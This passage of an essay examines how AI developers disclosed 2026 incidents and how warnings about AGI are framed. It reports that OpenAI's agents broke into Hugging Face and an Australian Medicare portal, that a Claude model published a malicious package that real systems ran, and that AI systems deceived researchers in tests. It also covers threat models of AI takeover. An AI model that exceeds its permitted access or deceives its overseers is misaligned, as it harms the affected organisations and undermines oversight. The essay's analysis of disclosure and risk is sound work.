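Hugging Face's notice of 16 July does well on most of the same items. The company stated which flaws it had closed, which kinds of data the intruder had reached, and what it did not yet know, including whether the attack had affected customers' data and which AI model was behind it. It asked users to do two things they could finish in a few minutes: replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

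But that request comes about halfway down, below a technical account of the attack. Someone who stopped reading after the first paragraphs would have learned a good deal about AI agents but not what to do. A blog post also comes with no alert, so it reaches only people who visit the blog or follow the news. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a way to be notified of future incidents. Hugging Face did promise to contact affected parties directly.

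Anthropic's post is addressed mainly to other developers, and in it the company clearly advises them to look for the same problem in their own tests. The post is less useful to some of the people affected. In one incident, a Claude model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the hosting registry removed it after about an hour. The post gives the number of systems but not the name of the package, so readers could not check whether their own machines were affected. Anthropic may have had good reason to protect the organisations involved. It passed technical details to the registry, which was better placed to trace the downloads.

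### Repeating and correcting a notice

A second message would have been most useful at Services Australia. Phoning its security staff, or copying the email to the Australian Signals Directorate, would have kept the warning from depending on one inbox. Kwon conceded this at the hearing, saying that OpenAI should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and send them regular updates.

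Public notices raise a different problem, because the first version is often incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI named its models as the attackers. It then gave updates on its blog and at a security conference, and published its technical report on 26 August. Dubach lists some of the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that two other incidents were separate from this one. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at the time and what it learned later. Mileti and Sorensen gave officials nearly the same advice about updates during a flood.

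On 3 August, Anthropic corrected the name of a test in its post and added a dated note at the end. That error was trivial, but if a company had to withdraw a statement that nobody's data was affected, people who had relied on the statement would need to know. A note at the bottom of an old page would not reach them.

### The case for waiting

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. Companies usually give this reason, and it has some merit. OpenAI was searching through billions of records, and many apparent intrusions must have been false alarms. If a company reported every suspicion, security teams would waste time investigating break-ins that never happened.

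The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of how sure a developer needs to be before sending a notice. If checking a notice takes the recipient two days of staff time, and leaving a real breach alone for another month does harm equal to 100 days of staff time, a notice is worthwhile when the chance that the breach is real exceeds 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and a small charity with no security staff might find a false notice much more burdensome. But a developer would have to be very unsure for silence to be the better choice. The cry-wolf effect is also a smaller worry here than with tornadoes, because most organisations would receive at most one such notice in several years. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October.

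Another weakness of investigating before sending a notice is that the affected party holds part of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored, and asked the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that one of OpenAI's internal addresses appeared in Hugging Face's records. Within hours the two companies settled what neither had been able to establish alone. In the Medicare case OpenAI spent four weeks without access to the agency's records, so a short early message might well have made its final account quicker and better.

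Security is a good reason to delay a public notice, but not a private one to the system's owner, who alone can close the hole. If the prime minister had announced the Medicare breach before engineers closed the hole, he would have told hackers where to look. But Services Australia did not learn of the hole until September, and anyone else who found it over the summer could have used it. Hugging Face did better by repairing the flaws before it published.

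Early reports also contain mistakes, as the Hugging Face case shows. The corrections there concerned which accounts and models were involved, but did not change what users should do, since replacing a token was sensible whoever the attacker was. An early notice does more damage if it recommends something disruptive, such as closing a hospital's booking system, or if it blames the wrong party. Developers can limit the first message to what they know, and recommend only precautions that would be worth taking even if the suspicion proved wrong. Kwon took a similar view, telling the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

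Companies seldom mention the legal risk of reporting, though it may matter more to them than any of this. After the Medicare breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). He was entitled to ask, but if the victim would probably never have noticed, a developer that thinks only of itself does better by keeping quiet. A legal duty to report changes that only if there is some chance of catching those who stay silent, and if the penalty for hiding an incident is clearly worse than the consequences of admitting it.

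### What the law requires

Three bodies of law set reporting duties for the developers of the most capable AI models.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
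| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| The EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the Act | From 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The same |

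If OpenAI had followed these deadlines from 12 August, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due on 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the code's and 27 August under California's. The report would have arrived 14 to 26 days before the email did. None of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because they all run from discovery. A developer can even postpone its deadline by not looking for incidents, and looking is expensive. OpenAI said in October that its review of past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day.

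The rules also probably would not have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent reading unpublished health statistics meets none of these conditions. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and the agent in the Medicare case was internal.

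More important, the reports go to public authorities, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered. A report to California's emergency office would not have helped Services Australia unless somebody at that office had passed it on. For an incident like this one, the most useful duty would be to tell the affected party within a short deadline and send the regulator a fuller report later. The regulator could keep a list of staffed contacts so that the notice doesn't end up in an inbox for tip-offs.

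Australia may make it mandatory to report dangerous AI behaviour. This is one of 18 recommendations from a government investigation, published on 10 November, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting requirement. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", which is consistent with how it acted in July. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that includes quick reporting of incidents, and hopes to reach one during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

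### A channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. The Hugging Face attack suggests why the two governments might need one. For several days Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were, and it reported the attack to the police. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If an American company's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had less reason to assume an accident, and they could have responded more seriously than by reporting it to the police.

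A channel gives each government a known address, which OpenAI lacked when it wrote to Services Australia, but a sender can only report what it knows. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until nine days after the attack began. Until then, an American official asked about it over the channel could honestly have replied that the United States knew nothing. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents call for a message, who answers at night, and how soon a developer must tell its own government.

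## The criteria applied to warnings of future danger from AI

Services Australia could close the hole in its portal once it knew about it. People who hear warnings of future danger from AI seldom have such a definite task, because the warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet. The main ones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at almost all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Experts disagree about when such systems will arrive, how likely they are to cause a catastrophe and what form it would take.

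*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 per cent. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

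### Acting before the options close

A warning about AI is timely if governments and developers can still prevent the harm, and they may lose options for doing so long before anything visibly goes wrong. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot take it back. Governments and developers may also lose options if AI systems begin to design their successors faster than people can check the work.

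Forecasts of when this might happen vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, a panel of experts estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute counted an AI as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, chose a far earlier date for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

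Others forecast a disaster instead of a technology. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, publicised a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) gives estimates by both men.

| Who | What they forecast | Forecast |
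|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| The institute's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, in a scenario | End of 2027 |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control over AI | 15% within three years |
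| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI | 10 to 20% within 30 years |

Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and no disaster, so the rows do not all contradict one another. Even with a median of 2050, AGI could arrive before governments are ready. The experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, so their forecasts imply a chance of very roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. If governments need 13 years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, starting in 2026 leaves about a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives before they finish, and starting in 2037 leaves about a 40 per cent chance. If the AI Futures Project's scenario is right, both starting dates are too late.

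Officials who wait for the forecasts to settle may wait a long time, because forecasters keep revising them. In early 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 40 per cent. By that November he put the chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50 per cent. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several forecasters and shows that only one moved their forecast earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

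Some recent warnings give a deadline for action instead of a date for the danger. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. This is more useful to a legislator than a median forecast of 2050, but nobody can check afterwards whether it was right. If 2027 ends without a disaster, critics will call the warning a false alarm, and Hinton could reply that the chance to prevent one has already passed.

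### From one sentence to a list of demands

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Hinton and two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman and Amodei repeated their warnings in 2026, and The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* describes what they asked for on 30 November. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written eight days earlier that superintelligence was arriving.

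| Date | Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads | That the world treat the risk of extinction as a priority |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang | That the whole industry leave its "default path" |
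| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | US laws that require risk assessments and outside evaluators, let the government halt a dangerous model, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |

The demands have become much more specific. The 2023 statement gave Congress no proposal to vote on, whereas Amodei's November essay could serve as the outline of a bill. Altman and Brockman also want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had asked for this kind of detail in September. He welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said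 that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

Repeated warnings about AI provide less confirmation than the same number of independent warnings would. Altman and Amodei signed a statement in 2023 and spoke again in 2026, and many of the signatories know one another's arguments well, so their warnings could all be wrong for the same reason.

The speakers also want different things. Amodei wants the power to pause, while Altman and Brockman want a ceiling. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for a ban on superintelligence. The advice for aftershock warnings was to stress the action that experts agree on. The nearest thing to an agreed position here is that AI companies should not decide the pace by themselves, and a joint statement limited to that point might be more persuasive than three competing plans.

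### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do in areas such as cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of its rules, the top grade, "Critical", applies to a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached that level.

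The phrase is compatible with almost any probability. A reader could take it to mean that Astra had nearly passed the tests for "Critical", that the tests were unfinished, or that the company's lawyers preferred caution. The scientists at L'Aquila could not rule out a major earthquake either, but they said that one was unlikely. OpenAI made clear its own response to the risk, which was to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, but it gave a hospital with old computers no guidance on what to do.

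On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The grade describes what the model could do without safeguards. The version on general release refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Someone who knows only the ordinary meaning of "critical" would find the release bewildering, and might conclude that the word means little. A public notice should therefore state both how dangerous the model is without its safeguards and how well the safeguards have held up in tests.

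Probabilities can be ambiguous too. Christiano's estimate in September was 15 per cent. In November he described an AI takeover as something like a coin toss if companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. A reader who misses that condition may think the risk tripled in two months. But if Christiano thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the condition being met, and no risk otherwise, the two figures would agree exactly (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). A headline that gives only the second figure omits the condition, so governments would not learn from it that they can change the risk by intervening.

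### Developers who warn and keep building

People who hear a warning look at what others are doing. If a man says that a dam is about to fail while he builds an extension to his house below it, few of his neighbours will leave. AI developers send a similarly confusing signal when they warn about superintelligence while racing to build it, and Independent Australia's *AI giants sound alarm while racing towards superintelligence* makes this complaint.

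He may still be right about the dam. Developers usually argue that if one company stopped, a less careful rival would take its place, and they give the same reason for wanting rules that bind everyone. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. He called that "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that sets the company back is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although six weeks is short if the danger is as great as he believes.

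Financial interest could lead developers to overstate the danger or to understate it, so readers cannot tell from the interest alone which way it has biased a developer. A warning that a product may soon outthink humanity also advertises the product, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time two weeks before Amodei's essay. Strict rules can also protect large companies from small competitors. But Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people whose salaries and share options depend on AI have reason to play down the danger, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes.

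It is easier to judge whether a warning is sincere when the person giving it gives something up. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, saying that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of what it was doing. His resignation is good evidence that he believed this, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether he was right.

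### Waiting for a fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He began with the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students sat still because the others did. He wrote that smoke is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm, but that people leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to fear looking foolish.

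Yudkowsky predicted that no advance in AI, short of AGI itself, would serve as a warning that everyone accepted. People would dispute what each advance meant, and experts who could not yet see how to build AGI would keep saying it was far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky reasoned that if even the inventors can be so wrong, people who wait until the danger is obvious to everyone will probably act too late.

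Grace (2021), who works at the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. She notes that people often ignore real fire alarms. The people in one filmed test stayed where they were, waiting for someone to tell them what to do. Groups more often become concerned gradually, as one person asks about a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering in roughly this way, without one event that convinced everybody.

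Events since then support Grace's view on whether people would speak up. By late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly describing the danger, so a politician who repeated their words risked little ridicule. Yudkowsky was right that experts would go on disagreeing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Embarrassment also explains little about why developers keep building AI after saying that they are afraid, and competition is a likelier reason.

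Grace also points out, more importantly for policy, that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and writes a rule that everybody must leave when it sounds. The person writing the rule does not look frightened, because there is no fire yet. Danger levels such as OpenAI's are an attempt to build such an alarm for AI, and they resemble the alert levels at Pinatubo. But unlike the officials at Pinatubo, OpenAI owns what it is assessing. It writes the levels, judges its own models against them and decides what happens next.

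### Do early alarms dull later ones?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect early alarms to make matters worse. *The Lemoine Effect*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises the first alarm, when the technology is still weak, and that others correctly dismiss it, so by the time the technology is dangerous, people have learned not to take that concern seriously.

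This resembles the cry-wolf effect, which appears to be small or absent for tornado warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence is that AI systems deceived researchers in laboratory tests in 2024 and 2025, and governments did next to nothing. But governments might have done just as little if those had been the first alarms, since nobody outside the laboratory had been harmed.

The break-ins of 2026 are a better test of the Lemoine effect, the idea that earlier alarms dull people's reactions to later ones. After the news that AI agents had entered a company's systems and a government portal, Australia opened an inquiry, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on new models. This counts against a strong version of the effect, which predicts indifference. A weaker version could still be true, because nobody knows how governments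 would have reacted without the earlier alarms.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would respond correctly to a warning shot, meaning a limited AI accident or misuse that could alert them to a larger danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, contrasts such warnings with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and fix them, but AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an accident involving a weak AI may lead to measures that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

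Much of the response in 2026 fits that prediction. Faster notices and better-sealed tests would help the next organization in Services Australia's position, but they would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. However, Amodei's proposed power to halt a model and the limits Altman and Brockman want are meant to address that larger danger.

The two claims together are hard to refute, because a weak response supports the first and a misdirected response supports the second. Researchers could test the first claim separately by having half the participants read about the harmless laboratory cases, then having everyone read about the attack on Hugging Face, and comparing how worried the two groups are.

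### The case that the warnings are wrong

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, because AI will filter most of the information people receive. If he is right, a law that only three or four companies can afford to follow would increase that danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's newest model amounted to AGI.

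El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges the argument behind both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument has three steps: AI improves itself explosively, this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence's goals turn out to be lethal to people. Disaster by this route requires all three, so its chance is 12.5 per cent if each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, and 73 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

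That is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls the disaster almost certain, but it does little to justify inaction, since few people would board an aircraft with a 12.5 per cent chance of crashing. To justify inaction, sceptics need to show that at least one link is very unlikely, or that the proposed precautions would do more harm than good. LeCun's worry about concentrated power is an argument of the second kind.

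Other critics object to the subject itself. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of these critics believe talk of extinction draws investment and attention to AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

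### How the public responds

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

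Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than extinction regardless of which headlines they had read. In the second experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, but the fall was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was the largest.

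Hoes and Gilardi showed participants only one set of headlines and did not measure how long the effect lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open whether talk of future danger distracts institutions. A regulator with ten staff has to choose what they work on, even if readers can worry about two things at once.

Worry does not necessarily lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. In the polls it cites, about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but people ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. This looks like the stage at which residents believe a flood warning but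 do not think it concerns them.

Trippenbach and colleagues write as campaigners for more regulation, and their explanations come mostly from general psychology. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. They also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war. They think it moved American viewers because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

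Their tests took place before the break-ins of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. The Business Times reports that growing public concern about AI and Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety laws more likely.

### Where the comparison with disasters fails

Forecasters can check their tornado warnings against thousands of tornadoes, but no one can check warnings of human extinction this way. The best substitute is to score the people who make forecasts about extinction on questions that will be settled sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The outcome will show who understands the pace of progress, but not who is right about whether superintelligence would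 kill people.

Without a reliable probability, the cost-loss rule is of little use in deciding whether to take a precaution. If a precaution did as much harm as 8,000 deaths and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the rule would justify the precaution at any probability above one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk of this kind from a one-in-a-billion risk, so the rule could justify almost any precaution. The rule is more useful for comparing precautions. Outside evaluators cost little and would be worthwhile on most estimates. A permanent ban would deprive people of whatever good the technology might do, so it needs a much stronger case.

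AI also has no equivalent of the National Weather Service, which employs the forecasters, issues the warnings and has no financial interest in floods. The people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that make them. Households, the usual audience for a flood warning, can do very little about superintelligence except vote and campaign. Protective action would have to come from a few governments and companies, each of which may be worse off if it acts alone.

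Unlike a flood warning, which does not affect the river, a warning about AI could speed up the development it warns about. A government that hears that superintelligence is close may decide to build it before its rivals do. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and rocketry. President Donald Trump has stressed the need to beat China in AI. According to TVW, his administration relies on a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

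### A warning rewritten

The 2023 statement is short and memorable, but it contains no date, no probability and no instruction that anyone could follow. A version that includes the five items the National Academies recommend might read:

"We, the researchers and company heads named below, are writing to the US Congress, and we have marked which of us own shares in AI companies. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can design their own successors. If they succeed, people could lose control of these systems, and in the worst case everyone could die. Our estimates of the chance of that within 30 years range from below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent. We cannot give a date. Pass a law by July 2027 that puts outside evaluators in these companies and lets the government halt a project. This may not be enough. Every six months we will report what has changed and why."

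The range of estimates is invented, and real signatories would have to supply their own.

| Item | What the new version provides | What nobody can honestly fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Names and financial interests | The judgement of a neutral warning authority |
| Hazard and consequences | Loss of control, and possibly everyone's death | How it would happen, or a probability based on past cases |
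| Location | Nothing, since the danger is global | A place that would be safe |
| Time | A deadline for Congress | When the danger will come, or whether July 2027 is early enough |
| Guidance | Two measures that Congress could pass | Evidence that they would prevent the disaster |

Replacing the range with its midpoint would make the message firmer, but it would repeat the mistake of Japan's first tsunami forecast in 2011. The deadline is also a judgement, and the signatories should be ready to explain why they chose it.

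Fewer people would sign the new version. Hinton, Altman and Amodei could all sign the 2023 sentence because it did not commit them to a probability or a law. Anyone who thinks the risk is real but opposes giving the government power to halt projects would have to refuse the new one.
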